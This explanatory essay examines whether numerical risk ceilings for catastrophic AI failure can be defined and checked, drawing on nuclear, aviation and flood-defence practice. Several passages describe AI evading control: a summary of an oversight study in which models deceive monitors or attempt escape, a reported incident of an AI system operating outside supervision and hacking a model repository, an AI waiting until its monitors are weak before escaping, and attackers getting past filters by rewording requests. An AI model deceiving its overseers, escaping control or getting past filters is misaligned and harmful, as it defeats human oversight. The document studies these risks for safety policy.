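# Numerical Targets for Catastrophic AI Failure Without Validated Risk Models

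## What is a numerical safety target?

A numerical safety target, or numerical ceiling, is a stated upper limit on how often a defined catastrophic event may happen, for example once in a million years. Regulators in several dangerous industries set such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers have to show that a design stays below the limit, usually well before it has operated for long enough to measure such a low failure rate.

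The idea is recent in AI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks from their frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, would be intolerable. The thresholds did not have to include probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketched a stricter regime in which developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits fixed in advance.

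### Risk, frequency and degree of belief

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined it through three questions about what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. They disliked the common shorthand of probability times consequence. An accident that kills one person every year and one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, but few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick instead proposed a curve that shows, for every level of damage, how often damage of at least that size occurs. A numerical ceiling caps one point on that curve, so a target such as "once in a million years" is incomplete until it also specifies the level of damage.

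Likelihood needs more care because people use "probability" to mean two different things. A frequency is a count over repeated trials or over time, such as three engine failures in 100,000 flight hours. A degree of belief is how confident a person is in a statement, which may be about something that happens only once.

Kaplan and Garrick put numbers on belief by comparing it to a random draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They use "probability 0.632" to mean the confidence you would have that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is expressing the same confidence, even though the race will be run only once and there is no frequency to count.

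The two ideas combine when a person holds beliefs about an unknown frequency. An engineer might be 90% confident that a certain type of plant has a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years. Once in 10,000 years is then an upper bound, meaning a rate that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, given the evidence and the stated confidence. A claim to have met a ceiling therefore contains two numbers, the rate and the confidence, but people tend to leave out the confidence when they repeat the claim. Two analysts may both give once in 100,000 years as their best estimate, one from decades of operating records and the other from little more than a hunch, and only the spread around each estimate would show the difference.

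Many of the numbers cited for AI risk are degrees of belief. When an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date at 5%, that figure does not come from counting failures, so it is not the same kind of quantity as an aviation failure rate.

A frequency also needs a unit, such as per flight hour in aviation or per reactor per year in nuclear power. The choice matters because a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years for each installation allows an average of one per century across 100 installations.

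### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

Very few of the thresholds now used for AI are numerical ceilings. Koessler and colleagues sorted AI thresholds by what they measure. Each type is a value, set in advance, above which a developer needs additional safety measures.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk, and their providers face stricter duties. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But it is a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

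A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers test for the ability and, if they find it, add protections or hold the model back. Capability is a surrogate measure, which people can measure and limit in place of the harm itself. It is more closely related to harm than compute is, though the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds focused mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less on how likely that was. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful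 uplift", the phrase companies use for the help a model might give someone trying to make a biological weapon. The phrase comes with no figure that would let two assessors apply it in the same way.

Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold could require that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This would limit marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, while a threshold for absolute risk would limit the total. Risk thresholds can also be purely verbal ("proceed only if the risk is low"), so a numerical ceiling is one kind of risk threshold.

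Many industries set two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which typically means continuing to reduce it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled type of threshold but also the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. This moves the difficulty to an earlier stage without removing it. Working out which level of capability would push risk past a limit requires a risk model, which describes the ways a capability could lead to harm and how likely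 each one is. If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, they are also too unreliable to set a capability threshold on their own. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and say that for now risk thresholds should inform both decisions without determining either.

### A small fault tree

In older industries the standard risk model is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a bad event back to combinations of smaller failures and is used to compute its probability from theirs. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a teaching text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to draw one. The analyst puts the bad event at the top and connects it to the faults below through logical gates. With an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power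 only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. With an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. For example, a valve is stuck shut if its hardware broke, somebody forgot to reopen it, or a test has closed it.

Suppose a chemical plant has a dangerous pressure surge once a year on average. The surge causes a catastrophe only if two safeguards, a relief valve and an automatic shutdown system, both fail. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 when needed.

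```
CATASTROPHE: 1 in 10,000 per year
 |
AND
 |-- Pressure surge starts: once a year
 |-- Relief valve fails: 1 in 100
 |     |
 |     OR
 |     |-- Valve jams: 6 in 1,000
 |     |-- Worker left it shut after maintenance: 4 in 1,000
 |
 |-- Automatic shutdown fails: 1 in 100
```

At the AND gate the analyst multiplies:

1 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

The analyst enters the surge as a frequency, in times per year, and each safeguard as a probability of failing when needed. Because the probabilities have no unit of time, the result is also in times per year. At the OR gate, the analyst adds 6 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000 to get 1 in 100. This sum double-counts the rare case where both faults are present. The exact figure is 1 − (0.994 × 0.996) = 0.009976, but analysts rarely calculate it when the probabilities are small because the sum is so close.

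This method lets engineers estimate how often a catastrophe will happen without waiting for one. A maintenance crew can learn that a valve fails about 1 time in 100 by trying it a thousand times, but nobody can run a plant for 10,000 years. Multiplying the probabilities also shrinks the estimate very quickly, so a third safeguard of the same quality would lower it to once in a million years.

This multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, so the shutdown system must fail only 1 time in 100 even when the relief valve has already failed. Vesely and colleagues therefore tell analysts to define the second fault as "B given the occurrence of A" wherever one failure affects the other. If a single fault, such as a power cut, can disable both safeguards, the catastrophe is more frequent than the calculated rate.

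A catastrophe rate of once in 10,000 years per plant can also add up to a substantial risk across many plants. A hundred such plants running for 50 years accumulate 5,000 plant-years, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is about 39%.

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting from the surge and branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. Each path ends in an outcome with its own frequency. Analysts usually combine the two methods, using fault trees to estimate the probability that each safeguard fails.

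Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the practice of estimating accident frequencies by combining fault trees, event trees and failure data. Its best-known result is core damage frequency, the estimated number of core accidents per reactor per year.

### What makes such a model validated

A validated risk model is one whose predictions have held up when checked against what happened. Validating a fault tree takes a complete list of failures, data on the components, and a comparison of the tree's predictions with events. Drawing a fault tree is easy, and any tree with numbers at the bottom will produce a number at the top, even if no one has validated it.

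Completeness is the hardest to be sure of. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst judges most credible, not all possible causes of failure. Any omitted route to the catastrophe would have joined the tree through an OR gate and added to the total, so omissions make the estimate too low. In the chemical plant, one overlooked route that leads to catastrophe once in 1,000 years would raise the true figure from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and the accuracy of the valve calculations would hardly matter.

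Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large application of fault trees and event trees to nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the critics had a point. They proposed adding a category called "other" for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. This is better than ignoring those events, but the estimate is loose. Operating for 500 years without a surprise is good evidence against surprises every 50 years, and almost no evidence about surprises every 10,000. No real tree is strictly complete, so a ceiling is justified only if the missing routes to failure are rare compared with the number being claimed.

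Component data matter because errors in the failure rates multiply, just as the rates do. If each safeguard in the example actually fails 3 times in 100, the catastrophe comes nine times as often, about once in 1,100 years. Kaplan and Garrick described three kinds of evidence for a component's failure rate: general engineering knowledge of the equipment, the record of the particular plant, and the record of similar plants elsewhere. They combined these using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief in light of new evidence. There is plenty of such evidence for a pump that hundreds of plants have used for decades.

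The model's estimates can then be compared with events. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but catastrophes rare enough to need a ceiling give far fewer chances to do this. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, some critics compared reactor risk models with the number of major accidents worldwide and complained that the models' estimates were significantly lower than simple statistics implied. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues wrote *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016) partly to answer them. Analysts can check the lower branches of a tree much sooner, by comparing predicted valve failures with actual ones, but this doesn't show whether they have combined the parts correctly.

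AI currently lacks all of these. Jackson and colleagues state that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, but that this does not hold for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. Touzet and colleagues report that historical records are missing and that tests close to real-world conditions are intractable, so estimates lean on expert judgement. Those estimates are also hard to compare with events, because the catastrophes in question have not occurred and Jackson and colleagues find near misses poorly documented.

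Anyone who proposes a numerical ceiling for AI has to establish whether the number can be defined and whether anyone can check it. Defining it means specifying the event, its severity, the unit of time or activity it is counted per, and the baseline it is added to. Even a clearly defined limit, such as one specified catastrophe in a million years, might leave a regulator with no way to tell whether a system released six months ago meets it.

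## Can a ceiling on catastrophic AI failure be defined?

The most widely quoted number comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, a newspaper interview from late 2025, quotes his argument that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of human extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

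The argument derives a limit on extinction from a limit on nuclear meltdowns, and the difficulty is deciding how much stricter the limit on extinction should be. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times stricter. An alternative is to keep the expected number of deaths the same. In a conversation reported in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell puts the death toll of the Chernobyl accident at around 4,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 2 million times as many. So even if every meltdown were as deadly as Chernobyl, the matching limit on extinction would be one in 20 trillion per year, which is far stricter than Russell's.

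It is also hard to say where this kind of scaling should stop. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% saves over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the loss could include every human life until the sun burns out. Counting those lives and scaling in proportion would give a limit that no technology could meet. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, and that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability. That's right, but a ceiling uses severity only to decide how much risk to accept, and somebody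 still has to estimate the risk separately.

Russell probably did not calculate his extinction limit from the meltdown figure, which has varied from one occasion to another. In February 2026, he again gave one in ten million as a requirement on European nuclear plants, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). But in The New World's *Germansplaining*, a column about a talk he gave in Munich, the meltdown figure is one in a million, while the extinction limit is still one in 100 million, with an asteroid strike as the comparison. It seems more accurate to treat his range as a judgement about what risk people should accept.

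Russell also compares the limit with the risk he thinks AI poses today. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which would be correct if they had a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. In Munich he gave a factor of 10 million, based on company executives' estimates of about one in ten, and in New Delhi he gave 10 to 50 million. The executives' estimates generally have no time period, so dividing them by an annual limit doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

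Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, did give a time period for his estimate. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report from September 2026, reports it as more than 10% over the next decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one. If Hubinger is even roughly right, AI is far over the limit whichever unit is used.

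### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate for themselves the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at everything. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who weighed the odds of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculation put the chance of a very advanced AI endangering humanity's existence at 90%.

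The calculation behind it is in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Tegmark and three of his students on what happens when a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one, the Houdini hides a flaw in a piece of code and the Guard looks for it. In another, set in a fictional AI company, the Houdini tries to escape. The other two were the party game Mafia, where villagers try to identify a secret killer, and a debate where a judge has to pick the correct side.

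They then rated the models at each game on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. They also took each model's general ability from a public leaderboard that uses the same kind of rating, and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability.

Finally, they used the lines to predict the results of a chain of supervision. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and supervises a stronger one, and so on up to the most capable system. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success.

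In a simplified case, whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours Guards. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. If equally capable models are evenly matched, the Guard wins a direct contest 9% of the time. With the gap split into two steps of 200 points, Guards win each step about 24% of the time and both steps 6% of the time. If the game instead favours Guards by 400 points, the Guard wins a direct contest 50% of the time, while Guards win each of the two steps 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time.

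Engels and colleagues predicted that, with a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, supervision would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the code game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in the debate. The 90% figure matches the predicted failure rate in two of the four games. Even the debate result is weak, because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time.

Applying the results of these games to a superintelligence requires several assumptions. The researchers chose the gap of 400 points, and wider gaps gave lower success rates. The gap is also wider than the spread among the 14 models listed in their online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which have general ratings from 1103 to 1377. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so the chains are extrapolations, and they acknowledge that errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely.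 The Houdinis deceived because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues would treat the success rates as an estimate of the chance of losing control only after researchers had repeated the work in more realistic settings. The 90% figure is therefore a result about four games, far from an estimate that a regulator could compare with a limit.

The Compton constant also has no time in it. It is the chance of failure in one round of supervision. If rounds recur at an interval τ, each has a chance p of failing, and any failure is permanent, then the chance of still being in control after time t is

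P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each monthly round has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after 69 months, or just under six years. To keep the risk below one in a million per year, each monthly round could have at most about an 8 in 100 million chance of failure. Engels and colleagues conclude that the time between rounds matters as much as the chance of failure in each round, since good policy could make the rounds less frequent.

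### One limit for each kind of harm

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators choose categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers bear the burden of proving they stay below it. Its example limits are 1 in 100,000 each for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control; 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions; and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

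The proposal presents these numbers only as illustrations, but they show how easily a limit can look complete when it lacks a unit, such as "per year" or "per model". If 1 in 100,000 applies to each year, the chance of at least one such event over 50 years is about 1 in 2,000. If it applies to each model and companies release 50 models a year, the chance reaches about 1 in 2,000 in a single year. The proposal includes a footnote to prevent similar confusion about a US nuclear safety goal of 0.1%, explaining that the figure is a share of other risks people face, not a probability over a period of time.

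Russell also favours separate limits. In a February 2026 interview with NDTV, he urged governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence". This amounts to fixing several points on Kaplan and Garrick's curve of frequency against damage. It avoids having to pick a single catastrophe to represent all of them, but each point still needs a precisely defined event.

### Which event counts

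Human extinction is the clearest event to define, but nobody will ever collect a record of human extinctions, so a limit on it can only limit somebody's degree of belief. Benthall also asks what people mean by the "similarly bad" outcomes they often mention alongside extinction. Without an answer, two assessors could apply the same limit to quite different events.

Mass death is easier to count, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal. People in the industry talk about a "Chernobyl-scale" AI disaster. When Gilman asked what that might look like, Russell described a cyberattack that disables a national power grid or an engineered pathogen. He compared Chernobyl's 4,000 deaths with COVID's 20 million, 5,000 times as many. The definition also has to say which deaths to attribute to AI. After a grid failure, most victims might be hospital patients, and Russell told Whitworth that some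 of his scenarios would kill people indirectly, through economic collapse. A workable definition might count deaths within a year that would not have happened without the AI system, but investigators could argue for a long time about which deaths would have happened anyway.

Loss of control comes in degrees. In 2026, as AFP reported, OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. *Affirmative safety* has a category called "widespread" loss of control, which covers AI systems that escape human control, "potentially leading to human extinction or other catastrophic harms". One reader could count the hack and conclude that the world has already had all the events the ceiling permits for a very long time. Another could exclude it because it was not widespread.

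Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so a regulator could count them, but using them to set a ceiling on catastrophes requires knowing what fraction become catastrophes. If one in 1,000 does, a ceiling of one catastrophe in a million years allows only one near miss in 1,000 years, which is still far too rare to measure. Allowing one near miss a year would meet the same ceiling only if at most one in a million became a catastrophe. Nobody can choose between these ratios without a risk model, and there is no validated one for AI.

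### Per year, per model or per conversation

Russell states an annual limit for the whole world but wants to enforce it on one system at a time, so somebody has to convert the global limit into a limit for each system. In Munich he argued that a developer should have to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared the requirement to a barrier across the track and contrasted it with merely slowing down.

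A ceiling could be set, for example, at one catastrophe in a million years for all AI combined. This example assumes 10 developers with 5 models each, and a billion users who each have 10 interactions a day, or 3.65 trillion interactions a year in total.

| Who or what gets a share | Size of the share |
|---|---|
| The whole world | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Each of 10 developers | 1 in 10 million per year |
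| Each of 50 models | 1 in 50 million per year |
| Each interaction | about 3 in 10^19 |

Russell's limits are 100 to 1,000 times stricter than this ceiling, so each model's limit would be between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 50 billion.

The last row is correct as arithmetic, but it is a poor way to state a safety requirement. It assumes that each conversation carries a separate chance of catastrophe. That might describe a model that occasionally gives a dangerous answer by chance, but not one with a hidden flaw that is present in every conversation from the start. If there is a 1 in 50 million chance that a model has a flaw that will certainly cause a catastrophe within a year, halving the number of conversations would not reduce the risk. An interaction is also an imprecise unit, since it might be a single question or a task that takes an AI agent all day.

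A limit per model matches the decision that developers and regulators make, which is whether to release a model. But as with a limit per reactor, the world's total risk grows with the number of models unless the regulator lowers the limit for each one. If every new model came with a fresh allowance, developers would also have a reason to argue that an updated version is a new model.

A regulator could also divide the ceiling unequally, giving larger shares to widely used models on the grounds that they bring more benefit, or holding some back for new companies. Some catastrophes couldn't be attributed to a single developer, for example if an attacker used one company's model to plan and another's to write the code. This is less of a problem for reactors, because an accident usually starts at a particular plant with a particular operator.

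An annual limit best suits a danger that stays about the same from year to year. With AI, much of the danger may come at particular moments, such as when a company first runs a system far more capable than the last. Russell compared a future with more powerful AI to the whole world boarding a plane that will take off and never land. A limit on the total chance of ever losing control suits that kind of risk better. An annual limit of one in a million allows a total chance of about one in 10,000 over a century.

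### Marginal or absolute risk

Whoever sets a ceiling must also specify whether it limits total risk or only the risk a system adds. For human extinction by an AI that escapes control, the two are the same if the baseline is a world without AI. They differ for biological attacks, which people could attempt without AI. A limit on total risk would then make developers responsible for risk they didn't create.

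Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose ten companies each sell a model that gives a terrorist the same useful help. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, since the terrorist would use one of the other nine. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, but the combined risk is no lower. A similar problem arises if each company compares its new model only with the previous one. Each increase in risk may be small enough to pass, but nobody measures the total increase.

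AFP reported that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, arguing that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate and make the industry less safe. Even if that is true, a ceiling on marginal risk doesn't restrain any company if they all measure themselves against their rivals. The solution is to use a fixed baseline, most simply a world without advanced AI, and divide one limit on the added risk among all developers. But estimating what would happen in that world becomes harder every year as AI spreads into medicine, security and other fields.

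A ceiling can be defined on paper. For example, a regulator could define a catastrophe as AI systems causing at least a million more deaths within a year than would have occurred without them. It could then require the probability of a catastrophe to stay below one in a million in any calendar year, and allow each of 50 models an equal share of that limit. A shared definition would let people debate the same target, even if they objected to these choices.

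### When an attacker chooses the moment

This framework handles misuse less well than accidents. A saboteur at the chemical plant in the earlier fault tree could wait until a maintenance crew had left the valve shut and then cause the pressure surge himself. The catastrophe would then need only the shutdown system to fail, and if he could disable that too, the probability would be close to 1. The calculated probability would be wrong even if every failure rate were correct, because the safeguards would no longer fail independently.

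AI safeguards have the same problem. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. That would be reassuring if requests arrived at random, but an attacker can try 10,000 rewordings. If each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work, and the attacker can then reuse and share it. Last year's rate is also a poor guide to next year's, because attackers learn and the model itself may enable attacks by people who couldn't have attempted one before.

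A ceiling that excluded misuse would leave out a large part of the risk. Russell told AFP that he thinks human misuse poses a higher risk over the next year or two than AI acting on its own. Yet developers are not well prepared to estimate the risk of misuse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts and tools people use with it. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

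One reply is that probability doesn't require randomness. Burglars choose when to act, but insurers can still price burglary because many burglars' choices average out over a large city. Far fewer capable groups are trying to kill a million people, so averaging works less well for catastrophes. A regulator can still treat probability as a degree of belief and set a limit on that, though it will be harder to check.

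A more practical reply is to split the number into how many serious attempts to expect each year and the chance that each one succeeds. If there are five serious attempts a year, an annual ceiling of one in a million requires each to succeed less than 1 time in 5 million. Estimating the number of attempts is mostly a job for intelligence agencies. Developers can work on the chance of success by paying skilled people to attack their safeguards, and they can state the result for an attacker with a specified budget, skill level and amount of time. This turns misuse into something closer to an engineering requirement, much as a lock might be rated for how long it resists a burglar with particular tools. The result doesn't cover attackers with more money, skill or time than specified.

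Loss of control may also require splitting the number. An AI system trying to escape could wait until its monitors were weak, so its safeguards would not fail independently either. Engels and colleagues treat supervision as a contest for this reason, and their equation has the same two parts: how often a contest takes place and how likely the humans are to lose it.

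## How did nuclear power, aviation and other industries set their numbers?

Russell took nuclear power as his model, and regulators there chose a value for their own ceiling in the 1980s by comparing the danger from a reactor with the dangers people living nearby already faced. Aviation authorities started from the accident record, and Dutch planners weighed the cost of higher dikes against the cost of floods. The US military set limits on the probability of accidental nuclear explosions and then had engineers design weapons to meet them.

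### Nuclear power: a small share of everyday risk

Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nobody had a method for estimating how often a reactor would have a serious accident. Regulators relied on cautious design rules and did not calculate the remaining risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical goals after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the proposals that followed.

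In 1976 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor per year for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1980 it added a goal of 1 in 10,000 for core melts, partly because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence. Earthquakes and sabotage, for example, can defeat several safeguards at once.

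Others reached the same figure with different arguments. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the industry to build. A fleet of 300 reactors at the limit would average one every 33 years. General Atomic, a reactor designer, tied 1 in 10,000 to the projected lifetime of the whole US nuclear programme. Three separate arguments produced the same round number, so people probably chose it partly because it was round.

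The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 limited deaths instead. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commissioners judged this ratio low enough that people nearby would have no special reason for concern. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, and many in the industry had argued for 1%.

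Operators can't easily relate a pump or a valve to a neighbour's chance of dying, so NRC staff translated the health objectives into limits on events inside the plant. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reconstructs the steps.

| Step | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% of that | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
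| Chance that the accident kills a given neighbour | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Accident frequency that just meets the objective | 1.7 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Limit after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The accident in the middle column is a "large early release", in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to leave. The accident in the right-hand column is core damage, and the staff assumed, as a worst case, that the containment building around the reactor always fails afterwards. The fourth row is the second row divided by the third.

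Staff derived the left-hand limit in the 1990s by working backwards from the prompt-death objective, using existing risk assessments. The core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 had been in circulation since 1980, and the calculation shows only that it meets the cancer objective with a factor of five to spare.

Both probabilities in the third row come from a risk assessment of one plant, Surry in Virginia. White notes that the accident behind the 4 in 1,000 figure was so rare that it contributed only about 0.2% of Surry's cancer risk. His figures for prompt deaths at Surry total about 1.6 in 100 million per year, roughly a thirtieth of the objective. The limits are therefore cautious for Surry, but a plant with a different design could have different probabilities.

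Background risks have also changed since the NRC set its figures. Accidental deaths in the US rose to 6.8 in 10,000 per year by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its objective and counted overdoses, the risk allowed from reactors would rise by 36%. White doubts that overdoses belong in the total, because the policy refers to accidents that people are "generally exposed" to. Cancer deaths have fallen, so updating the other objective would make it stricter.

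The NRC had more trouble with a third number because it chose the number before defining the event. Its 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. Staff tried for several years to define "large release". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, which no one had intended, and the Commission let them stop.

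The health objectives leave out several things that would matter for AI. A 1983 trial version excluded sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring it. The objectives also do not cover contaminated land, and the Commission again declined to add a goal for it after the Fukushima accident.

Most importantly, the NRC's objectives limit the risk to an individual and ignore how many people die together. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but the NRC did not adopt this. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the catastrophe, so the prompt-death objective would allow a 1 in 2 million chance of human extinction per year. That is 50 to 500 times looser than the range Russell proposed. Justifying a stricter limit requires arguing that losing everyone at once is worse than the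 same number of separate deaths, which is plausible but isn't part of the nuclear derivation.

### Aviation: working down from the accident record

Unlike nuclear regulators, aviation regulators had a long record of accidents. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance that accompanied JAR-25, the former European code for large aeroplanes, starts from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of these accidents came from problems with the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical power, which gives an allowance of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all systems together.

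An engineer who works on one system can't tell whether the whole aircraft is within that allowance, so regulators divided it up. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step. Suppose a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of pitch, whatever combination of faults produced it. Each condition then gets a hundredth of the allowance:

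1 in 1 million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

Accounts of the starting point differ. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an opinion piece in a helicopter magazine, puts the rate in the 1970s at about four accidents per million hours from all causes. A tenth of that is four per 10 million, but regulators chose one per 10 million because a new target should improve on the past. In this account, the target requires a fourfold improvement on the existing record, whereas in the European version it requires new aircraft only to match that record.

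The figure of 100 is an assumption, and the total depends on it. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause one accident per million hours, ten times the allowance. The limit for a single condition also looks less extreme across a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, and 100 of them would be expected to cause nine accidents.

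The limit also loosens as the consequences become milder. Failures that are "hazardous" but short of catastrophic may occur up to about once in 10 million hours, and "major" ones up to once in 100,000. This resembles Kaplan and Garrick's idea of limiting a whole curve of frequency against damage.

The one-in-a-billion figure has always been a limit on one failure condition at a time, not on plane crashes in general. It also leaves out the 90% of accidents in the original calculation that had other causes. People who cite it as the risk society accepts from flying understate that risk by a factor of about 1,000.

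To copy this method for AI, a regulator would need a rate of past catastrophes, the share caused by the models themselves, and a rough count of the ways a model can cause one. AI has no such rate, and the ways a general-purpose model could fail are much harder to count, even roughly, than the ways an aircraft can lose pitch control.

### Dikes: the cost of safety against the cost of a flood

In February 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up the Delta Committee to plan better defences, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high the dikes should be. His method, published in 1956 in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, calculates an acceptable level of risk instead of starting from one.

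In its simplest form, the calculation adds the cost of raising a dike to the cost of the floods that will still happen:

total cost = kX + (p₀e^(−αX) × V) / δ

Here X is the height added in metres and k is the cost per metre. The current yearly chance of a flood is p₀, and α is the rate at which that chance falls as the dike rises. V is the loss if the land floods. Dividing by the yearly discount rate δ converts an expected loss in every future year into a single sum today.

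Each extra metre costs the same but prevents less damage than the last, so at some height it stops being worth building more. Setting the derivative to zero gives the flood frequency at that height:

p* = δk / (αV)

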